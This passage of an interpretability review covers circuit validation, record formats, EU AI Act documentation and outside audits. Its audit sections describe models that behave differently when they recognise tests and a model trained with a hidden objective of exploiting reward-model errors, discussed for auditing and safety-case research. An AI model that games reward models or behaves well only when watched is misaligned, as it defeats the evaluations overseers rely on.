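Li and Subramani (2026) provide the closest evidence on other tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second discovery method. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

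These results don't fill any cell in the grid, because the models are different and MLPs make up much of the circuits. But they are a good reason not to assume that the 26 heads are specific to one task. *Talking Heads* (2024) is another, since it found that the S-inhibition heads are also active in a task about lists of objects and in ordinary text that is about to continue a list, such as "serotonin, dopamine, and...".

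The 87% still has no confidence interval. The intervals from Asiaee are for smaller circuits and a different score.

The case study also notes that nobody had varied the strength of the intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did so to study compensation. They varied a component's signal on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway to the signal from a contrasting prompt, and −1 is that prompt's signal in full. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

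$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

With $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, for example, the component normally lowers the score by 0.5 but raises it by 0.5 once the signal is neutral. This looks like a backup switching on, although the component's rule has not changed. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative slope. This partly fills the gap. It covers how other heads respond, but not how performance falls as all 26 heads are gradually ablated or when other tasks begin to suffer.

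Evidence now also comes from retrained models. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the end of the sentence. A set qualified if copying its heads' outputs from a sentence with a different answer made the model switch to that answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture trained from different random seeds. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. The test covers only the last step of the task, but it rules out a general claim that models with this architecture use three heads for that step.

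Evidence from other models is older than the case study suggests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced heads for this task in GPT-2 Medium. Head 19.1 suppresses the repeated name, which helps the model, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppress the correct one. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers three sizes of GPT-2 as well as LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, it found a small subspace of the activations through which an intervention could reverse the answer. This is evidence that intervening on subspaces, rather than on counterparts of the 26 heads, can control the behaviour in several model families.

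*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tests automatically found GPT-2 circuits on sentence patterns other than the one used to find them. With edge attribution patching, the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence pattern had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that same pattern. Because the circuit failed there, its results on other patterns can't show much about whether a good circuit would transfer.

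The verdict under the framework's rules would therefore still be "causally suggestive". The next tier requires an interval for the main score and a test of these 26 heads on unrelated tasks. Both are feasible on a model as small as GPT-2 small, so it is odd that the field's most closely studied circuit still lacks them.

### A compact record

The record below puts the original evidence next to later work, as of early December 2026.

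| Field | Original study | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 26 heads retain 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference | A later test by causal scrubbing recovered about half (Variengien) |
| Intervention | All other heads replaced by averages over three-name sentences, MLPs intact | Scores range from below 0% to above 100% under other choices (Miller and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty | No interval | Intervals only for smaller circuits and another score (Asiaee) |
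| Main assumption at risk | Ablation does not change what other heads contribute. Backup heads violate it | Seven of ten heads respond in a predictable way (Ahmad and colleagues) |
| Alternatives | A smaller circuit is closer to the full model's score | Other analysis choices lead to different circuits (Mahale) |
| Prompts | 15 English templates | Circuit no longer matches the model if the correct name repeats (Nainani and colleagues) |
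| Other models | First look at GPT-2 Medium | Similar steps in Pythia (Tigges and colleagues). Number of heads at the last step varies with the seed (He and colleagues) |
| Other tasks | Not tested | Some heads also act on lists (*Talking Heads*). All 26 together: not tested |
| Registered predictions | None | Two of three passed, one unresolved (Kadu and colleagues) |
| Code | Public, needs an old library version | |
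| Grade | Causally suggestive | Unchanged |
| Next experiment | | Ablate the 26 heads and measure unrelated tasks, with intervals |

The grade is the least informative row. A reader who wants to reuse the finding about name mover heads would learn more from the rows on prompts and other tasks.

### Objections to grading

Grades can suggest false precision because many of their conditions involve a threshold, and a small error near the threshold can change the result. For claims that a given number of heads is enough, He and colleagues found that when the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, the claim still passed 38% of the time when the rate was estimated from 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. Barez and colleagues, who propose scoring interpretability methods on five dimensions, concede that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

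Mechanistic Validity avoids numerical grades for this reason. Its tiers are meant to mark differences in kind, such as the step from one causal experiment to several independent lines of evidence. This works for a condition like "someone tested other tasks", but sufficiency "within a stated tolerance" still depends on a threshold. For such conditions, the record should give the score, its interval and the cut-off so that readers can see a near miss. He and colleagues also offer a stricter test, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough and wrongly certifies a claim at most 5% of the time. In seven chat models, it certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range registered in advance, so an auditor could estimate beforehand how many interventions the test would need.

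An author can game the grade by choosing unrelated tasks that the circuit was never likely to affect, or by narrowing the scope until every test passes. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, the framework cannot be gamed, because more evidence of one kind never makes up for missing evidence of another. That rule blocks one strategy but not these two. A narrow claim is legitimate, but "Validated" alone doesn't show whether the scope is a toy model or a deployed one. Printing the scope next to the grade would help, and so would letting someone other than the author choose the tests.

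Graders may also disagree. The framework's own pages give different tiers to the same circuit, and there is no published test of whether two people who apply it reach the same verdict. Even on a simpler task in Lin and Liu's audit, two coders barely agreed on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. The usual response, as with GRADE, is to record a reason for each step so readers can see where two graders differed. This makes disagreements easier to resolve, but a company that needs a yes or no within days can't wait for that. Before anyone uses the tiers for such decisions, several people should grade the same findings independently and publish how often they agree.

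Fixed criteria make some parts of a grade less subjective. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three of them (preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality) into formal statistical tests and applies the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Tests that can distinguish these cases are a better basis for a grade than a general impression of rigour.

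The last objection is that standardization is premature, because interpretability is young, its methods change quickly, and a standard could lock in today's habits. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts reveal where people disagree, and that organising a much larger literature later would be harder. They expect general approaches such as activation patching and steering to last even as particular tools are replaced, much as good programming practice has outlived many programming tools. They also think people should test and refine an auditing system in practice before adopting or trusting it.

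*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the field has no agreed end goal and so no shared idea of success. Tiered grades have the same problem. The top tier in Mechanistic Validity requires knowing what every component does, which suits researchers who want a complete explanation. A team that only needs a steering vector to work reliably could do everything right and remain near the bottom. Both groups can use record fields such as the metric, the ablation and the untested conditions, so it makes sense to standardise those first. A grade should name the use it is for, and it should stay optional until independent graders usually agree.

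## File formats, tools and repositories for reuse

A person can work out what "the name mover heads in GPT-2 small" means, but a program needs the exact model and list of components, and an intervention it can run. Several existing tools store some of this information, but none of those described here stores a whole record, and they don't all use the same names for the same things.

### What a program needs

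To reuse a finding, a program has to load the right model, locate the right components, repeat the intervention and compare the result with the original. Here is a machine-readable entry for the indirect-object circuit. The attention head and the 87% figure come from Wang and colleagues, but the file names, hashes, versions and maintainer are made up.

```json
{
  "id": "ioi-26-heads/v2",
  "replaces": "ioi-26-heads/v1",
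  "model": {"name": "gpt2-small", "weights_hash": "3f9a..."},
  "components": [
    {"kind": "attention_head", "layer": 9, "index": 9, "count_from": 0}
  ],
  "intervention": {
    "action": "replace_with_average",
    "target": "all heads not listed",
    "values": "three_name_averages.safetensors",
    "script": "rerun.py"
  },
  "data": {"prompts": "ioi_prompts.csv", "hash": "81c0..."},
  "software": {"transformer_lens": "2.18", "rerun.py": "commit 5d2e..."},
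  "expected": {"metric": "F(C)/F(M)", "value": 0.87, "tolerance": 0.02},
  "licence": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "maintainer": "Example Lab, records team"
}
```

A full entry would list all 26 heads. It would include a hash of the weights because a developer can change the files without changing the model's name. The saved averages matter because Miller and colleagues found that the score depends on how many three-name sentences go into them. A program that recomputed the averages could therefore get a different score even with a correct script. The entry also needs a licence, so that other people have clear permission to copy or adapt the files, and a maintainer responsible for fixing the script when a library changes.

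A record needs to define even the kind of component it refers to. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a Python library of the same name for finding, testing and using circuits. By default, an "MLP neuron" in this library is one of the numbers that the MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, of which GPT-2 small has 768. Most researchers use the term for one of the hidden values inside the MLP, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer, but library users have to select that option. "Neuron 500 in layer 8" is therefore a valid address under both definitions, and a program using the wrong definition would ablate the wrong component without producing an error.

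### Neuronpedia and SAE releases

Neuronpedia is an open-source website where anyone can look up components of open models and experiment with them. According to its *Introduction*, the site covers 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, and SAE features.

In its Python library, Neuronpedia identifies a feature by model, source and index. For example, `gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232` is feature 4232 of a 16,000-feature SAE for the attention in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's older *SAE Features* page gives a different format, with an @ sign after the model and a colon before the index. Neither format includes a version or a hash, so the same address could refer to a different feature if the underlying files change.

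A feature page shows the texts that activate the feature most, and often a description written by a language model, sometimes with a score. Visitors can add comments and test the feature on their own text, and programs can download the data. The page is a good way to check what a feature responds to, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does. Heap and colleagues' results on random networks are a reason not to rely on the description scores.

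Users can also upload a steering vector to Neuronpedia and run it. Neuronpedia's example is a "dinosaurs" vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When asked for a one-sentence story, the steered model writes about the last dinosaur. The upload consists of a label, the model, the layer (20), the point in the layer where the vector is applied, the vector and a default strength of 44. Another user can repeat the intervention from these fields alone. The example has no field for how often the intervention fails, which users would need to know before relying on it.

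*Attribution graphs*, which are closer to circuits, map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features usually come from *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active units. The format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires the model's name, the prompt, the nodes and the weighted links between them. The software version, pruning thresholds and feature source are optional, and there is no field for a licence or intervention results.

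A graph can therefore pass the site's validator without identifying the dictionary its features come from. For graphs that use Neuronpedia's own feature pages, the format combines the layer $l$ and the feature's index $f$ into one number:

$$n = \frac{(l+f)(l+f+1)}{2} + f.$$

The graph identifies feature 4232 in layer 3 by the single number 8,973,962. A program can recover the layer and the index from this number, but not which of several dictionaries for that layer the researcher used. Researchers may also host the feature details on their own server. If that server goes offline, readers lose access to the texts behind the graph's labels.

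The format has no field for interventions, so anyone who tests a graph by intervening on its features has to report the outcome elsewhere. This is odd, because the software can already run interventions. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that finds these graphs and lets users annotate them and intervene on the features. The developers tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

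SAE releases usually come with a configuration file. In the format of SAELens, a widely used library, the file gives the type and size of the SAE and the model and layer it reads from. This is enough to load the SAE, but claims about single features, such as "found in 4 of 5 SAEs", need their own records. A record should also give the library's version as well as the SAE's name, because the loading code changes. Neuronpedia, for example, published a migration guide for SAELens version 6.

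### Libraries and benchmarks

Users of pyvene, a library from researchers at Stanford, can describe an intervention in a configuration, save it with any trained parts, and share it for others to load. This covers the "intervention" field of a record well, but the saved file doesn't include a claim about what the intervention shows. NNsight is more flexible because users write interventions as ordinary Python code that runs inside the model. The code can express almost anything, so it is hard for another program to extract the component or the metric from it. Seth and colleagues point out that NNsight has no standard way to specify a task.

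As Lan and colleagues describe it, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) ranks methods on standard tasks that cover both finding circuits and locating the variables of a causal model. It provides paired prompts, metrics and leaderboards with private test data. An engineer can use the leaderboards to choose a method to try, but not to find out what a particular head does.

CircuitKIT comes closest to a record for circuits. Its saved file contains the task, the model's name, the discovery method and its settings, the type of component and a score for every component. All thirteen of its discovery methods save files in this format, and its tools for evaluation, pruning and steering can read them. A separate report stores the test results. Users can put a whole analysis in a text file and rerun it with one command.

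The common format makes methods easy to compare. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and checked each circuit's top 15 components against a list of "canonical" heads from Wang and colleagues. The three methods based on edge attribution patching found nine or ten of these heads. Another method, contextual decomposition, found none, and twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests. The canonical list has 15 heads, although the published circuit has 26, so even a reference list should have an identifier and a version.

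A second example in the same paper shows why a score must be shared with its settings. In the main comparison, the default method scored 1.000 when the researchers patched everything outside the circuit and 0.698 when they ablated it. In a demonstration with the same method, model and task, the scores were 0.970 and 0.332. The two runs probably used different settings, but the printed summary leaves out the random seed, the number of examples and the share of components removed. The saved file includes the discovery settings, so anyone sharing a result should share that file rather than a screenshot of the summary.

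Version 1.0.0 is the library's first stable release. It depends on the 2.x series of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is still to come. Its licence is "source-available", so anyone can read the code, but the terms may restrict some uses, and a company should read them before building an audit tool on the library.

### Describing the test without the code

Croissant Tasks is a format for describing machine-learning evaluations. It extends Croissant, a dataset format that Hugging Face and Kaggle already support. A task has fields for its input, output, implementation, computing environment, evaluation and subtasks. The format relies on the fact that code becomes outdated faster than a description of what it should do. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) want AI agents to write new code from these descriptions, which would make each rerun a replication.

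They tried this on five benchmark papers. An agent first turned each paper into a Croissant description, capturing 97.4% of the fields on average. An agent then wrote code to reproduce one model's results per paper, with at most three prompts from a human. Experts judged that it implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly when working from the Croissant description and 90% when working from the paper. The whole difference came from one brain-scan benchmark, so the trial shows that the format can work but is weak evidence that it works better than a PDF.

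The most useful idea in Croissant Tasks for interpretability is that it separates a *problem* from its *solutions*. One file defines the test and leaves gaps, and other people publish files that fill them. For example, the problem could consist of GPT-2 small, the 15 templates, the ablation and the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would be one solution, and the naive circuit, which is half the size, would be another. Croissant Tasks has no property for an intervention, so interpretability researchers would have to add one.

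Software can catch some, but not all, of the problems in a structured record's content. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes research files designed for AI agents, with an automatic check that required fields are present and links work. In a second check, an AI agent looks for weak arguments. In tests on flawed files, this agent caught all 23 fabricated claims and 91% of missing falsification conditions, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments.

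| Resource | What it identifies | What a program can rerun | What has no field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia feature page | Model, SAE, feature | The feature on new text | Tests of a claim about what the feature does |
| Neuronpedia attribution graph | Model, prompt, features, links | Pruning of the graph | Results of interventions, licence |
| SAELens configuration file | Model, layer, type and size of SAE | The SAE | Claims about single features |
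| pyvene | Model and components | A saved intervention | Claim and scope |
| NNsight | Whatever the code names | The code | Any standard description of the task |
| MIB | Tasks, paired prompts, metrics | The scoring of a method | What a component does |
| CircuitKIT | Model, task, method, component scores | The whole analysis | Assumptions, predictions, outside replications |
| Croissant Tasks | Data, implementation, metrics | The evaluation, with new code | Components and interventions |

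The last column mostly contains the fields that need judgement.

### A proposed review platform

Lan and colleagues want a website for these parts of a record. Researchers would post hypotheses, evidence, code and partial results in shared repositories, and others could comment on them, continue them or start their own versions. On separate pages, users would propose guidelines and debate them with links to experiments. To reward this work, each person's profile would list their reviews, replications and negative results, as a GitHub profile lists code. This "continuous reviewing" would supplement peer review by allowing comments years after publication.

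They also outline a protocol with three layers, so that a rule agreed in discussion ends up in software:

- **Community rules**, which people write and revise. One might be "compare every circuit with random circuits of the same size".
- **A schema**, which turns the rule into fields, such as the number of random circuits and their scores.
- **A machine-readable protocol**, with scripts that reject a file if the fields are empty, or recompute the scores.

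The rule and fields here are illustrations. Lan and colleagues describe what each layer is for but don't supply a finished schema, and they expect one to emerge as guidelines mature. Records written before the schema exists will need converting.

The existing project most similar to the proposed platform is ARBOR, from Bau Lab. Its users post questions about the internals of reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results on a page for each experiment. ARBOR helps people do new research together, while the proposed platform would focus on verifying studies and developing guidelines.

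The platform has no users. Lan and colleagues admit that it depends on active engagement "which we have not gathered yet", and they plan to test the idea with surveys and workshops. They cite the technical discussions on LessWrong as a sign that people would take part. Those discussions are some evidence of demand, but they are also a reason for researchers to stay on LessWrong, where the readers already are.

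In the public views, votes could hide or remove claims and the reasons attached to them, which seems risky. This would reduce clutter, but later users need to see failed replications even when they are unpopular. A safer rule would let votes change the order of entries but not remove any test that has data and code.

### What happened to nanopublications

Biologists and computer scientists have tried something similar with *nanopublications*. A nanopublication is a single scientific statement in a form that software can read, such as "this gene is associated with this disease". It has three parts: the assertion, its provenance (where the evidence came from), and details of who published the nanopublication and when. Many have an identifier that contains a hash of the content, so nobody can alter the statement without changing the identifier. A correction is published as a new nanopublication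 that points to the old one.

By 2018, there were more than ten million nanopublications. Software had generated most of them by converting existing life-science databases, and writing one has not become a normal part of publishing a paper. Interpretability records could also be generated from existing data, since Neuronpedia and CircuitKIT files already contain part of what a record needs. Reuel and colleagues likewise built their evaluation cards largely by collecting existing data.

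The format suits some findings better than others. "Head 9.9 copies names" fits in one short assertion, but the 87% means little without the ablation, the metric and the prompts. Software that passed on only the assertion would omit the claim's limits, so the smallest unit a database exports should include the claim, its scope and the intervention used to test it.

### When researchers change units

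A record can also become hard to use because researchers stop working with the units it describes. Most current tools use learned features or directions, but in autumn 2026 several researchers argued for going back to individual neurons. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general conclusion a working hypothesis.

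In related work from Anthropic in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A record for a neuron should therefore describe its output as well as its input. It should also give the sign of the activation, because positive and negative activations add opposite vectors.

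The case for neurons is not settled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew about twentyfold. An explanation in terms of neurons could therefore become much longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

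Trained tools are still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with a working probe therefore has no reason to discard it or its record.

Neurons and attention heads do have one advantage for storage, which is that they are part of the model. Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small can still find head 9.9, whereas feature 4232 means nothing without the SAE it came from. A record about an SAE feature should therefore include:

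- a copy of the SAE's weights, or at least the feature's encoder and decoder vectors
- the exact point in the model where the SAE reads activations
- the prompts, with the feature's activation and the effect of the intervention on each one
- the claim about behaviour, in words that don't depend on the feature's number

With these, a later researcher can rerun the intervention without using SAEs for anything else. They can also look for neurons whose output vectors point in a similar direction to the feature's, then ablate those neurons on the saved prompts. If the behaviour changes in the same way, the result is a new finding linked to the old one. If the feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, there may be no short way to describe it in terms of neurons, and the original direction is still the best description.

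The next type of unit to be recorded may not be numbered. Neuronpedia now offers natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into plain English. A record of such a result would need the activations, the English text and the version of the translating model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from fully decomposing models towards work with nearer-term safety uses, such as monitoring and investigating unwanted behaviour. The "kind" field in a schema should therefore accept new types of unit, each with its own definition, so that old records stay readable as types are added.

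## Using records in regulation and outside audits

A record that any program can read is still of little use to an outside auditor who can't load the model. Companies also don't have to write one. None of the provisions that researchers usually cite from the EU's AI Act requires evidence from inside a model. The Act is still the most obvious law under which to use interpretability findings, because it requires companies to document how certain AI systems work.

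### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main documentation rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The table follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The provider documents the system's general logic and main design choices | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
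| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The provider assesses the measures for human oversight, including those that help deployers interpret outputs | Same |
| Article 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supplies instructions | Same |
| Article 14 | The provider makes it possible for people to oversee the system, interpret its output and override it | Same |
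| Article 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

Point 2(b) of the EU AI Act's *Annex IV* comes closest to requiring an explanation of a model's internal mechanism. It covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the assumptions behind the design, what the provider wants the system to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The point as a whole concerns design specifications, and nobody designs the circuits that training produces. One could still read the phrase about parameters as requiring an explanation of a network's weights, but the provider of a hiring tool could probably satisfy point 2(b) by describing the inputs, the training objective and the score below which the tool rejects a candidate.

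Point 2(e) is about helping deployers interpret outputs, which doesn't require explaining the computation that produced them. Comparison with the European Commission's earlier copy of *Annex IV* confirms that the 2026 amendments changed neither point.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features seems to have nothing to describe. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A well-explained confidence score might be enough to meet that requirement.

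Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could give such an explanation without inspecting the model's activations. It could tell a rejected applicant that software had scored the application, that missed payments had lowered the score most, and that an employee had made the final decision.

The dates in the table come from the EU AI Act's amended *Article 113*. The earlier date applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national systems for checking compliance. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, and the EU AI Act's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as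 its starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

Mahale describes the Annex IV documentation as an account of how a system reaches its decisions, which goes further than "general logic". A provider who did file a circuit would also face the instability that Mahale measured. The statement for people affected by a decision differed in 39.5% of pairs of specifications, even in its simplest version, which had only two possible answers.

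A provider could still file a record voluntarily, because most of it fits under Annex IV. The interventions could go under point 2(g), which covers test logs and requires dated and signed test reports. Point 3 covers limitations, point 4 covers why the performance metrics are appropriate, and point 6 covers changes to the system over its lifetime. But no point covers replication by an outside team, so a provider could easily leave out a failed one.

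The Commission could make some of these fields compulsory, since Article 11 lets it amend Annex IV in light of technical progress. Doing that for circuits now would be premature because few findings have been tested on the kind of system the Act covers. The unfinished technical standards are probably a better place to start, because they could specify what a provider must report if it relies on an interpretability finding.

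### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. To help providers comply, the European Commission publishes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has three chapters. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations by a range of methods, which can include interpretability but don't have to.

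The code's provisions on access are more useful to an interpretability auditor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, for example to activations, gradients and logits, and to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

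With that access, an evaluator could train a probe or ablate a circuit, but the access provision doesn't require either. A finding about the version with the fewest safety measures may not hold for the version that customers use, so the record has to identify both versions.

The code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply whether or not a company has signed the code.

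### What a system card lets outsiders check

Developers report most of their safety evidence in *system cards*, long documents they publish with a new model. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with the model recognising that it is being tested, is a good case for checking how well such evidence fits a standard record.

| Field | What belongs in the entry | Can outsiders check it without the weights? |
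|---|---|---|
| Claim | Subtracting the direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8% on these tests | Only the 0%, if they have the tests and the same version of the model |
| Intervention | The direction, the pair of prompts behind it, the layer and the strength | No |
| Baseline | The rate after subtracting unrelated directions of the same size | No |
| Assumption | The direction affects recognition of tests and nothing else | No |
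| Scope | One model on Anthropic's alignment tests | Partly, by running the unmodified model on other tests |
| Replication | The same experiment by an independent team | No |

The claim and the broad method are public, which is enough for another developer to try the same experiment on its own model. The replication field is the hardest to fill because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so an outside team can repeat the experiment only if Anthropic gives it access. An entry of "not attempted" could therefore reflect a lack of access, whereas anyone who doubts a finding about GPT-2 small can test it. A record for a closed model should state who could have attempted a replication as well as who did.

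### Ways to check a finding on a closed model

Users of a closed model can send it prompts and read the answers, and some services also return logits, but an ablation requires deeper access. Such access makes it easier to steal the weights, tamper with the model or work out how it was built, so developers have reasons to refuse it. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) uses a matrix to compare the risks of different kinds of access. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, whose legal powers are different.

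There are at least four ways round the problem, and they verify different things.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it verifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | Auditors run their own experiments on the developer's computers | The reported numbers, plus any new baseline or prompts the auditors choose | Whether customers use the same model |
| Third-party rerun | An independent body holds a secure copy of the model and runs the record's script | The reported numbers | Whether the metric and the claim are right |
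| Results on open models | Anyone repeats the method on a model with public weights | That the method can work | Whether the finding holds in the closed model |
| Sealed files | The developer deposits hashes of the weights, prompts, scripts and results with an outsider | That nobody has changed the files since that date | Whether the results came from that model |

Of these options, only supervised access lets an auditor look for a different explanation in the closed model itself. In the hypothetical triage audit, for example, the auditors found the problem only because they could try another metric. A third-party rerun is cheaper and would be adequate for routine updates to a record that auditors have already examined closely.

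Sealed files are weak evidence by themselves but make spot checks much stronger. Suppose a developer stores the results for 10,000 prompts and gives an auditor the hash. The auditor then picks $k$ prompts at random and watches the developer rerun them. If a share $q$ of the stored results is false, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If 5% of the recorded results are false and the auditor reruns 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is about 95%. The developer can't correct the bad entries after learning which ones the auditor picked, because that would change the record's hash. The record also needs a tolerance for each result, because the same experiment can give slightly different numbers on different computers. The reruns wouldn't reveal that a developer had run the whole experiment honestly but on the wrong model, so the auditor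 should also confirm the hash of the model's weights during the same visit.

An automated checker such as MechEvalAgent could do the reruns inside the developer's network and release only its report, so no outside person would see the weights. The auditor, rather than the developer, would have to control the checker's permissions.

### The blind auditing game

Giving auditors more access increases the developer's risk, so it matters how much that access helps auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where they gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it.

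The objective involved *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training and have systematic errors. The researchers taught the model about such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded, so it had learned something closer to a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly than a list of separate habits.

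Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for interpretability in particular. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An access rule that gave auditors activations but no training data might help much less. There were also only four teams. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with limited access.

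The researchers had also planted the objective, so there was something to find. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean that the model has no hidden objective or that the auditors missed it. More games of this kind would help to tell these apart, because they would show how often a given audit method finds a planted objective. Suppose a method finds 75% of them and never raises a false alarm, and that before the audit there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective. After a clean audit, the chance would be

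$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 2.7\%.$$

A record of a clean audit should therefore include the method's success rate on planted cases. Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, in which case 2.7% would be too low.

### A record in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for things like nuclear plants and railways. A record would enter one as evidence for a specific step, as in this hypothetical case for a model that handles customer accounts:

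- **Main claim:** the model takes a forbidden action in fewer than 2% of sessions.
- **Test evidence:** it took none in 500 test sessions. If a forbidden action had probability $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{500}$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx 0.6\%$. A rate above 0.6% is therefore unlikely, at least in sessions like these.
- **Objection:** the model may behave well because it recognises the tests.
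- **Interpretability evidence:** with the direction for recognising tests subtracted, it took a forbidden action in 5 of 500 sessions, or 1%.
- **Assumption:** subtracting the direction stops the model from recognising tests and changes nothing else.

The recorded result, 5 out of 500, doesn't establish a rate below the 2% limit. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 2.3%. Readers couldn't see this from a safety case that quoted only the average.

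The company also has to decide what to do if someone later downgrades the record. Lan and colleagues' proposal to link claims to the evidence they rely on would let the company see which step of the argument has lost its support.

| Later change to the record | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|
| The script no longer runs | The evidence stands for now, but nobody can recheck it, so the repair needs a deadline |
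| A corrected count raises 1% to 3% | The result contradicts the main claim unless the company shows that the intervention caused the extra failures |
| The finding fails outside English | The case covers only English sessions until there is new evidence |
| The developer fine-tunes the model | The case does not cover the new version until someone reruns the experiment |
| The assumption turns out to be false | The objection about recognising tests has no answer |

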